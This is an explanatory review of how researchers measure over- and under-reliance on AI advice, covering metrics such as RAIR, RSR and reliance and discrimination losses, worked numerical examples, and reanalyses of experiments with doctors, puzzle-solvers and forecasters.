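Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add an ethical reason. If an AI's advice leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, the AI contributes to the harm in a way that it does not when the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. They also leave out the rare cases in which someone's first answer matches the AI's advice and they change it anyway, because it is doubtful that such a change counts as reliance.

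However, an AI that confirms a wrong answer may stop the person from checking it, and RAIR and RSR miss this because they leave out cases where the two agree. Campagner and colleagues try to recover some of the lost information by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. They count it as appropriate reliance when the person becomes more confident and both the person and the AI are right, or less confident and both are wrong. Reported confidence is weaker evidence than a changed answer, but it can show that a confirmation had some effect.

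The remaining cases can also be few. In the 100-case example, RSR depends on only 15. If a person and an AI were each right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the person would be right and the AI wrong in about 9% of cases, or between one and two questions per participant in a 16-question experiment. In Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine, with advice from an AI that is normally right 86% of the time. To get more usable disagreements, the researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which made its advice much less reliable than it normally is.

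Participants who saw only the AI's verdict gave up a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time (the RAIR) and a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%). They switched at almost the same rate whether the AI was right or wrong. The high RSR therefore mostly reflects how seldom they switched, and does not support Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that people could recognise wrong advice to a large extent.

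RAIR and RSR therefore need to be read together. If someone switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of whether the AI is right, RAIR equals that share and RSR equals the rest, so the two add up to about 100%. A sum clearly above 100% is evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad. The sum was 101.5% for the hotel-review participants, or 108.3% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. It is 120% for the person in the 100-case example.

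*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies these measures to advice from language models, instead divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. In the 100-case example, these rates are 60% and 40%, so the ratio is 1.5. A value above 1 means that people follow right advice more readily than wrong advice. But someone with rates of 6% and 4% would have the same ratio, even though they failed to switch to right advice 94% of the time.

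Schemmer and colleagues have given two definitions of how high RAIR and RSR must be for reliance to count as "appropriate". In 2022 they required both to be better than a random choice, which means above 50% for a yes-or-no decision. In 2023 they required complementarity. The person in the 100-case example meets the 2022 definition, with 60% on each measure, but just misses the 2023 one.

### A good decision with a bad result

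All of these measures judge a decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this "outcome-graded" reliance and argues that it is a poor standard, because chance alone can make the same behaviour appropriate on one occasion and inappropriate on the next. The alternative is "strategy-graded" reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate when one would expect it to do better than oneself.

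The difference is clearest when people cannot detect the AI's mistakes. Suppose the person in the 100-case example knows only that the AI is right 75% of the time and that they are right 65% of the time. Their best policy is to follow the AI in every case. Their RSR would then be 0%, the worst possible score, and all 25 pieces of wrong advice would count as over-reliance under the simplest measure. Schemmer and colleagues accept the point about undetectable errors, and they intend their measures for tasks in which a good share of the AI's mistakes have a pattern people could learn to spot.

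Strategy-graded reliance is fairer to the person but harder to measure. An AI may be better than a doctor on average but worse on blurred images. The doctor should expect it to do worse on a particular image only if they know about this weakness and can see the blur. A researcher therefore has to work out what information the person had and what they could have done with it, while outcome-graded measures require only the right answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* offers one way to do this, by comparing people's decisions with the best decision that the available information allows.

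Counting also gives every case the same weight. If a person and an AI are both close to guessing, it hardly matters whose answer the person picks, but a wrong choice adds as much to the count as accepting an AI's claim that an obviously broken leg is healthy. Mistakes may also differ in how much harm they do. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, but each counts as one accepted mistake.

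Many language model outputs can't be counted until the researcher decides what "right" means for them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that these outputs can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, a programmer may accept a hundred lines of code that work as intended but contain one security flaw. The researcher could count this as one case of accepting wrong advice, or as ninety-nine lines of good advice and one of bad, and the over-reliance rate would be very different.

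Finally, RAIR and RSR require participants to give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this made their participants less willing to switch, which may partly explain the low RAIR. They suggest that researchers could instead predict the first answer from data on how unaided people handle the same cases. Participants would then not have to give a first answer, but researchers would be estimating it rather than observing it.

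### Higher accuracy without better judgement

These difficulties matter even when accuracy goes up, since it can rise simply because people follow the AI more often. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show why with a simple calculation in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

Take a yes-or-no task in which the AI is right 70% of the time, and a person who follows it in some share of cases, A, but has no idea when it is right. They can reach a right answer in two ways, by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice:

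accuracy = (A × 70%) + ((1 − A) × 30%)

A person who chooses at random when to follow the AI scores 50% if they follow it half the time, 58% if they follow it 70% of the time, and 70% if they always follow it. With any AI that is right more than half the time, following more of its advice at random raises accuracy without any improvement in the person's judgement, because each extra piece of advice is more likely to be right than wrong.

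If a redesigned screen in the 100-case example persuaded the person to adopt the AI's answer in all 40 disagreements, their score would rise from 74 to 75. A researcher who measured only accuracy would record a small improvement. RAIR would rise from 60% to 100%, while RSR would fall from 60% to 0%, because the person would no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes.

Two changes to a system can raise accuracy by the same amount while having opposite effects on how often people follow the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues start with a person who follows an AI that is right 70% of the time. The person follows half of its advice, chosen at random, and scores 50%. One change makes the person follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. The other makes them follow 90% and reject only correct advice. Both changes raise the score to 60%. The first person has become good at spotting wrong advice but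 should follow the AI more often, while the second has almost stopped judging the advice and judges it badly when they do.

Schoeffer and colleagues also applied the calculation to earlier experiments. In one by Liu and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with help from an AI that was right about 67% of the time. One group followed 85.9% of the AI's recommendations and was right 61.5% of the time. Following the same share at random would have given an accuracy of about 62.5%, so there is no sign that these participants could tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

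Luck can also make a person seem to improve on the AI's advice. If the 70% accurate AI gives ten recommendations and someone follows seven of them at random, they have an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI. In a short experiment, a fair number of participants may therefore outperform the AI without being able to spot its mistakes.

The calculation uses only final answers, so it can be applied to the many real decisions in which nobody records a first answer. But it again can't distinguish following the advice from agreeing with it by coincidence. If the person in the 100-case example ignored the AI, their answers would still match its advice 60% of the time and they would score 65%. Someone who followed 60% of the advice at random would expect to score 55%. The extra ten points look like skill in sorting good advice from bad, but they come from the person's own knowledge of the task.

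## Over-reliance measured against the best achievable decision

In the 100-case example, the person scored 74 with the AI's help and would have scored 75 by always following its advice, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But 16 of their 26 errors came from accepting wrong advice and only 10 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

Real experiments produce the same puzzle. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier experiments in which an AI explained its recommendations, and in every one the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one of them, people predicting income categories were right 65% of the time unaided and 73% of the time with the AI, which was right 75% of the time alone. That looks like under-reliance, but *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo,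 Wu, Hartline and Hullman) cites three studies in which most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice.

The usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, has been criticised for combining two problems. People may misjudge how often the AI is right overall, and so follow it too often or too seldom. They may also follow it about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct the overall rate, while helping them pick the right cases may take better explanations or a reason to think harder. Counting only accepted and rejected advice doesn't show which problem a group has.

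### The baseline, the benchmark and two losses

Guo and colleagues treat an AI-assisted decision as a choice between a person's recommendation and an AI's. In a two-step experiment, the participant first gives an answer, which serves as the human recommendation, and then chooses between it and the AI's. The researcher must also set a payoff, S, the number of points an answer earns given the truth. In the simplest case, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none.

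The reliance level, γ, is the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

For yes-or-no questions, this is the same as the switch fraction. Guo and colleagues add a standard to compare it with, based on an imaginary rational chooser who knows how often the person and the AI are right in each recognisable kind of case and always picks the recommendation with the higher expected payoff.

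If the chooser has to adopt one policy for all cases, either always the person or always the AI, the resulting score is the rational baseline:

R∅ = the larger of E[S(person's answer, truth)] and E[S(AI's answer, truth)]

(E stands for the expected, or average, value.) The joint output has to beat this score to count as complementarity.

If the chooser can look at each case and at both answers before picking, the score is the rational benchmark. Writing v for everything visible in a case:

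R = E[the larger of E[S(person's answer, truth) | v] and E[S(AI's answer, truth) | v]]

The chooser's reliance level is the appropriate one. A real person over-relies if their level is higher and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues assume that an explanation adds no information beyond the case and the AI's answer, so explanations do not raise the benchmark. Under this assumption, explanations can help only by making it easier for real people to use the information they already have.

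The value of rational complementation, Δ = R − R∅, is the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues imagine the same chooser held to the real person's reliance level. The chooser ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the person's, and follows the AI from the top of the list down until the quota runs out. Call the resulting score Rᵐ, and the real person's score B. Then:

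reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases. Because both are measured in payoff, harmless errors add little to them, whereas a simple count treats all errors equally.

### The 100 cases again

To apply this to the 100-case example, suppose at first that the rational chooser has perfect foresight and always knows whose answer is right.

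| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's reliance level, γ | 21 of 40 disagreements | 52.5% |
| Appropriate reliance level | 25 of 40 disagreements | 62.5% |
| Rational baseline, R∅ | Always follow the AI | 75 |
| Rational benchmark, R | 50 + 25 + 15 | 90 |
| Value of rational complementation, Δ | 90 − 75 | 15 |
| Best score at the person's reliance level, Rᵐ | 50 + 21 + 15 | 86 |
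| Person's actual score, B | 50 + 15 + 9 | 74 |
| Reliance loss | (90 − 86) ÷ 15 | 0.27 |
| Discrimination loss | (86 − 74) ÷ 15 | 0.80 |

The benchmark is 90 and not 100 because in ten cases both answers are wrong, and the chooser has to pick one of them.

By this measure the person under-relies on the AI, even though they accepted 16 of its 25 wrong recommendations. In ten of those 16 cases their own answer was also wrong, so they should have kept their own answer in only six. In ten other cases they should have switched to the AI's answer but did not.

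Most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong cases. The two losses add up to 1.07, and a total above 1 means that the joint output scored below the baseline, here by one point.

The reliance loss of four right answers is what a perfect chooser would lose by following the AI 21 times instead of 25. The real person would gain much less from the same correction. They kept their own answer in 19 disagreements, and the AI was right in ten of these and they were right in nine. If they switched to the AI's answer in four of the 19 at random, they could expect to gain about a fifth of one right answer. Persuading people to follow the AI at the ideal rate is therefore of little use if they do not know when to follow it.

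### When nothing distinguishes the cases

Nobody has perfect foresight, and the verdict on the same person changes with what a chooser could have known.

At the other extreme, suppose nothing visible separates the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. A rational chooser would then follow the AI every time, because it is right more often than the person, so the appropriate reliance level becomes 100%. The benchmark falls to 75, the same as the baseline, and the two losses cannot be calculated because Δ is zero. The person under-relies by a wide margin but gets only one fewer answer right as a result.

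As an intermediate example, suppose the cases are images, and the person and the AI disagree on 20 clear images, of which the AI gets 17 right, and 20 blurred ones, of which the person gets 12 right. A chooser who can see the blur and knows that it predicts who is more likely to be right should follow the AI on clear images and the person on blurred ones.

| What the chooser can tell | Appropriate reliance level | Benchmark | Best score at a reliance level of 21 in 40 | Verdict on the person |
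|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose answer is right in every case | 62.5% | 90 | 86 | Under-reliance |
| Whether the image is blurred | 50% | 79 | 78.8 | Slight over-reliance |
| Nothing | 100% | 75 | 70.3 | Severe under-reliance |

The person behaves and scores the same in all three rows. To claim that someone over-relied on an AI, a researcher therefore has to specify what that person could have known about when the AI fails.

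The person scored 74, which is higher than the 70.3 in the bottom row, the expected score from following the AI in 21 disagreements picked at random. So they may have had some sense of when the AI was right. But luck alone would produce a score of 74 or more about 18% of the time, and 40 disagreements are too few to tell skill from luck.

Raees and Papangelis dispute that following an AI blindly can ever be appropriate. They hold that people who adopt all the advice of a highly accurate system, and score well as a result, are merely complying with it. The dispute is partly about what "appropriate reliance" means. Following all the advice does not demonstrate appropriate reliance if the term means a skill, but it can qualify if the term means making the best decision available. Sometimes following everything is the best decision, and a person who then rejects some advice just to show independence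 will make more mistakes.

### Hotel reviews: an AI that people could hardly improve on

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to data from three well-known experiments. In the earliest, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every right answer. The AI was right 87% of the time. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance.

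Different groups saw different amounts of information along with the AI's verdict:

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The verdict alone | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap of the words that mattered most to it | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that more help from the AI improved people's decisions, and that people could to some extent tell when the AI was right. They measured trust as the share of the AI's verdicts that people followed, which was 78.7% in the heatmap group. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, someone who followed that share at random would decide correctly about 71% of the time. The heatmap group decided correctly 72.5% of the time, which shows very little ability to tell good advice from bad.

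In the reanalysis, every group scored far below the AI alone. At the same levels of reliance, participants would have scored far below it even if they had chosen perfectly when to follow it. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because the answers of people who are close to guessing add little to those of an AI that is right 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. A researcher could learn this before recruiting for the main study by calculating Δ in a pilot.

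A small Δ also makes the losses hard to compare across experiments, since both are divided by Δ. A group that falls ten percentage points short of the benchmark has a total loss of 10 if Δ is one point, but 0.5 if Δ is 20 points.

Guo and colleagues also looked at why the accuracy statement worked slightly better than the heatmap. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that saw the statement had a lower discrimination loss. They suggest that knowing the AI's accuracy helped people tell when it was more likely than they were to be right. It is hard to see how, since the stated accuracy was the same for every review.

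Lai and Tan found further support for this when they falsely told people that the AI was only 50% accurate. Those people still followed it more, and scored higher, than people who saw no figure. Participants seem to have taken any number as a reason for confidence. Explaining that 50% meant "5 out of 10" removed most of the effect.

### Admission questions: over-reliance that cost little

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that the AI would not be much better than the people using it. One task was 20 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI got 65% right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked unaided. The other groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence, either with no explanation or with one of three kinds: an argument for the AI's answer,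 arguments for its top two answers, or one or two arguments depending on its confidence.

In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either the AI alone or unaided people. Those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score did about 20% better, in relative terms, than unaided people. Adding explanations did not improve results significantly. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is correct.

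Guo and colleagues confirm that participants over-relied, meaning that their reliance levels were above the appropriate level. This barely lowered their scores, since a rational chooser held to the same reliance levels would have scored nearly as much as one free to choose any level. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, which was large. People with AI beat the baseline but covered only a small part of the distance from it to the benchmark.

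The question format may partly explain why over-reliance reduced accuracy so little. With four options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The person's choice between the two answers can then move the reliance level away from the ideal without affecting accuracy.

A designer who read the original result might try to make people more sceptical of the AI in general, which would lower reliance but leave scores about the same. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people tell which answers are likely to be right. Most explanation methods describe how the AI reached its answer, but Guo and colleagues would prefer to show how often the AI is right in similar cases. This may be difficult, because all of Bansal and colleagues' assisted participants could already see the AI's confidence in each answer, and their discrimination loss was still large.

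### Re-arrest predictions: similar scores, different losses

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 online workers to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years of release. Each participant judged 14 offenders unaided, learning the outcome after each one, and then 25 with a statistical tool that was right about 66% of the time. For these 25, one group saw the tool's risk estimate before answering, while the other answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise. Everyone gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction.

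Participants were about equally accurate whether they saw the estimate at once (57.4%) or answered first (57.6%). Always predicting "no" would have been right 58% of the time, because 58% of the offenders were not re-arrested. Final probabilities were on average 16.1 percentage points from the tool's among people who saw the estimate at once and 13.3 points among those who answered first, the reverse of what Fogliato and colleagues had expected.

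Guo and colleagues found that the two groups differed despite their equal scores. The baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the estimate immediately, so the same accuracy was a somewhat worse result for that group. The group that answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the rate at which people followed the tool closer to the ideal without helping them see when it was wrong.

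This is weaker evidence than the LSAT result. On the yes-or-no task, both groups' final answers differed from the tool's equally often, in 34.6% of cases. The difference in reliance loss must therefore come from the cases each group received and the unaided answers the analysis attributes to them, but the group that saw the estimate immediately never gave unaided answers for those cases.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that people are better at giving probabilities than at yes-or-no predictions, partly because the probabilities scored higher. Their scoring rule alone produces some of that gap. It awards one point minus the squared error, so a participant who answered "50%" for every offender would score 0.75, while one who tossed a coin to choose yes or no would average 0.5. Their stronger evidence is that people's probabilities scored higher with the tool's help than without it, whereas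 their yes-or-no predictions did not.

### Can researchers know the best achievable score?

To calculate the benchmark, a researcher needs the probability that each recommendation is right given everything visible in the case. If there are only a few kinds of case, the researcher can estimate this by counting how often each recommendation was right for each kind. But every hotel review is a different text, so the data contain only one outcome for each. A decision-maker who learns from those data will appear to know every answer in advance, and the benchmark will overfit by treating chance outcomes as predictable.

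To address this, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they accept the overfitting and treat the experiment's data as the true distribution. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and let the chooser apply only one policy per group, as in the example of clear and blurred images. Ignoring details cannot raise an ideal chooser's expected score, so this estimate errs on the low side as long as the groups are large enough to avoid overfitting. They check this by testing the groups on held-out data.

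Their main results use the upper bound. They repeated all three analyses with the lower bound and report that every conclusion held. One sentence in their appendix swaps the two groups in the re-arrest study, but this looks like a slip because the figure's label agrees with the main text. The repeated analyses are good evidence that the choice of bound doesn't change the conclusions of these three experiments, but it may matter in others. In the 100-case example, basing the benchmark on the blurred images instead of perfect foresight lowers it from 90 to 79 and changes the verdict from under-reliance to slight over-reliance. Researchers should therefore report both bounds and be wary of any verdict that depends on which one is used.

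No grouping method can make up for missing first answers. Lai and Tan, like Bansal and colleagues, compared separate groups, so they did not record what assisted participants would have answered alone. Guo and colleagues' model treats the human recommendation as a random draw from the answers people give to the same question. If a participant who would have agreed with the AI anyway is paired with a draw that disagrees, the analysis counts that participant as having followed the AI.

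The re-arrest study recorded first answers for half of its participants, but these were spread over 3,523 offenders. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reused this half of the data and kept only the 1,983 offenders whom at least two people had assessed. One or two answers are weak evidence of how people in general would judge a case.

### Whose payoff, and whose knowledge?

The benchmark also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient is healthy, the AI reports cancer, and the AI has a 30% chance of being right. If all mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should ignore the AI. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 3 from ignoring the AI (30% of 10) and 0.7 from following it (70% of 1). The doctor should then follow the AI even though it is probably wrong, but a researcher who scored only accuracy would call this over-reliance.

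In each of the three experiments, Guo and colleagues scored yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers by accuracy alone, but participants may have had other goals. In the re-arrest study, when people put the chance of re-arrest below 50%, they still predicted a re-arrest about a quarter of the time. Their pay depended on accuracy, so this was a mistake by the experiment's standard. It may come from difficulty with percentages, but it would also make sense for someone who thought missing a re-arrest was worse than wrongly predicting one.

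Real judges have aims besides predicting re-arrest. Fogliato and colleagues compared participants' predictions with the sentences that courts had passed. Each step up in the seriousness of the crime raised the odds of a prison sentence by 63%, but raised the odds that participants would predict re-arrest by only 5%. A judge who departs from a risk tool because the crime was serious is not misusing it, but a benchmark based on predicting re-arrest would count the departure as a loss.

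"Over-reliance" is relative to a payoff that someone has to choose and defend. This is not a flaw in the method, because a researcher can put any payoff into the formulas. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper that researchers may assume a payoff that participants do not share.

The benchmark also allows only a choice between the person's answer and the tool's, which Guo and colleagues list as a limitation. People who receive a number often settle somewhere in between. Suppose the true chance of re-arrest is 50%, the person says 30% and the tool says 70%. Under the squared-error rule, a compromise of 50% has an expected score of 0.75, while either original answer has 0.71. A compromise can therefore outscore a rational chooser who knows the true chance but must pick one of the two answers, so the benchmark is no longer an upper limit on performance.

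The remaining objection is that real people do not know what the rational chooser knows. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for the limited information available at the time of the decision. Guo and colleagues' chooser partly meets this condition, since it sees only the case and the two answers. But it also knows how often people and the AI are right in similar cases, which the researcher works out afterwards from thousands of decisions. Participants in the re-arrest study received no feedback on the cases where they had the tool's help, so they had no way to learn where it tended to fail. They also spent little time on each assessment, with a median of ten seconds.

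A chooser who knows only a few broad groups of cases is closer to a real person, so the lower bound narrows this gap but does not close it. The benchmark and related measures are best read as limits on what is possible. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, defines the value of an AI's advice by how much it would help if used optimally, and notes that people may misinterpret it or give it too much or too little weight. A large discrimination loss therefore shows that participants could have gained by choosing better, but not that they were careless. The easiest way to recover the loss may be to give them information they never had.

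## What experiments have found about over-reliance

When researchers plant mistakes in an AI's advice, people accept many of them, including doctors who have taken a course in checking AI output. But people also reject much correct advice, and in several recent experiments this hurt their decisions more than accepting wrong advice did. Most remedies have changed how often people follow the AI but have done little to help them follow it only when they should.

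### Physicians who received wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which version each physician had received.

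Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The average covers all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. Some of that loss may come from missing the good advice that the other physicians received on those three cases, rather than from being misled by the planted errors. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell how much was harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* does cite evidence of harm from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the level without AI.

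Researchers call this tendency automation bias and first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

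Doctors may respond differently to mistakes a model makes by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, saw an answer from a system built on Meta's Llama 4 with links to its sources, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After a wrong first answer, they adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time (the RAIR), and after a correct first answer, they rejected wrong advice 64.6% of the time (the RSR). These rates sum to about 129%, so the physicians could often tell good advice from bad, although the RSR is based on only 48 decisions.

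### Reasoning puzzles and film trivia

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They tested this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

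In the first experiment, about a third of the 359 participants worked on puzzles alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

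The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Accuracy is a better measure of that influence. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The 14-point fall includes puzzles for which participants never opened the chat, so the effect when they did was probably larger. People with access were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), even though about half of the advice was wrong.

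Most experiments force people to answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model they used got almost all of the questions wrong.

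In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. A later experiment with 812 people also recorded confidence. When no money was at stake, access to the model cut accuracy from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. In the last experiment, the model's advice appeared whether or not anyone asked for it, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

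Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This holds only if participants could have known how bad the advice was. Someone used to getting good answers from chatbots might reasonably expect one to know about films. The strategy-graded view judges a decision by what the person could have expected, so on that view some of this behaviour was reasonable, even though the experiment was designed so that the advice would usually be wrong. The jump in confidence is harder to excuse, since participants evidently did not treat the answers as uncertain.

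### When people reject good advice

Under-reliance was a larger problem than over-reliance for the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. The reported figures imply that the AI was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have exceeded their final accuracy of 82.6% if they had always followed its advice. They gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice 17 times, but kept a wrong answer despite right advice, or changed to another wrong one, 61 times.

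Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar imbalance among 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was wrong for a quarter of the listings. Three independent experts had set the correct answers. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, depending on what else they saw, well below the AI's 75%. They also followed more than half of the wrong advice.

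In *More Isn't Always Better*, people's reluctance to follow an AI varied with the task. When a single AI disagreed with their prediction of someone's income, they switched to its answer 54% of the time. They switched only 33% of the time when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, although the AI was equally accurate on both tasks. One participant said they "couldn't let the AI take responsibility". Psychologists call the avoidance of algorithms that outperform people "algorithm aversion". One cause that Macnamara lists in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* is the belief that people, unlike most algorithms, can explain and answer for their decisions.

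Experts playing a game they care about came much closer to ideal reliance. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one phase, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, and then gave its final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right answer, and wrong advice led them to drop a right answer of their own 1.7% of the time. These rates are low partly because teams had no answer, or little confidence in theirs, in about half of the cases, and so had little reason to resist advice.

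In the other phase, players raced to answer first, and a team could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering for them. Choosing whether to mute is a decision about delegation, because the team has to make it before seeing the AI's answer. Gor and colleagues estimated how each team would have done if it had muted its AI at other times. Eight of the nine teams did better than if they had left their AIs on throughout. But 73% of muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by almost half a round on average. Teams therefore relied on their AIs too much more often than too little, but under-reliance was the larger mistake when it occurred.

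### Following more or following better

A remedy for over-reliance can change how often people follow the AI without helping them judge when to follow it. The table shows the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that people followed. If the gap between the two widens, people have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

| Task | Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap, in points |
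|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | Verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| Used-car prices | With explanations and separate photo and text verdicts | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |
| Dermatology questions | Physician finds no citation that supports the answer | 34.0% | 8.0% | 26.0 |
| Dermatology questions | Physician finds at least one | 76.9% | 65.2% | 11.7 |
| Income predictions | Three AIs, split two to one | 46% | 40% | 6 |
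| Income predictions | Three AIs, unanimous | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| Reoffending predictions | Three AIs, split two to one | 31% | 25% | 6 |
| Reoffending predictions | Three AIs, unanimous | 54% | 58% | −4 |
| Reasoning puzzles | No incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles | Incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The gaps can be compared only within a task, because the experiments count different cases. The dermatology and prediction rows cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, the car rows cover all decisions, and the puzzle rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

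### Explanations

Mishra and colleagues wanted to give people a reason to doubt the AI when they should. They had GPT-5.1 judge each car three times: from the photographs alone, from the written specifications alone, and from both. One group saw only the verdict based on both. Other groups also saw the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both. The researchers expected people to be more wary of the AI when the photograph and specification verdicts disagreed.

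It did not change their decisions. The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed, and then people followed the combined verdict more, whether it was right or wrong. Participants seem to have treated agreement as proof that the AI was right, but Mishra and colleagues had selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two verdicts agreed or not.

Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice. Accuracy was highest, at 66.9%, in the group that saw everything, compared with 61.8% in the group that saw only the verdict. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, people who followed the same shares of advice at random would have scored about 62% and 57% respectively. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from following the AI more often,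 as Bansal and colleagues also found for law-school admission questions.

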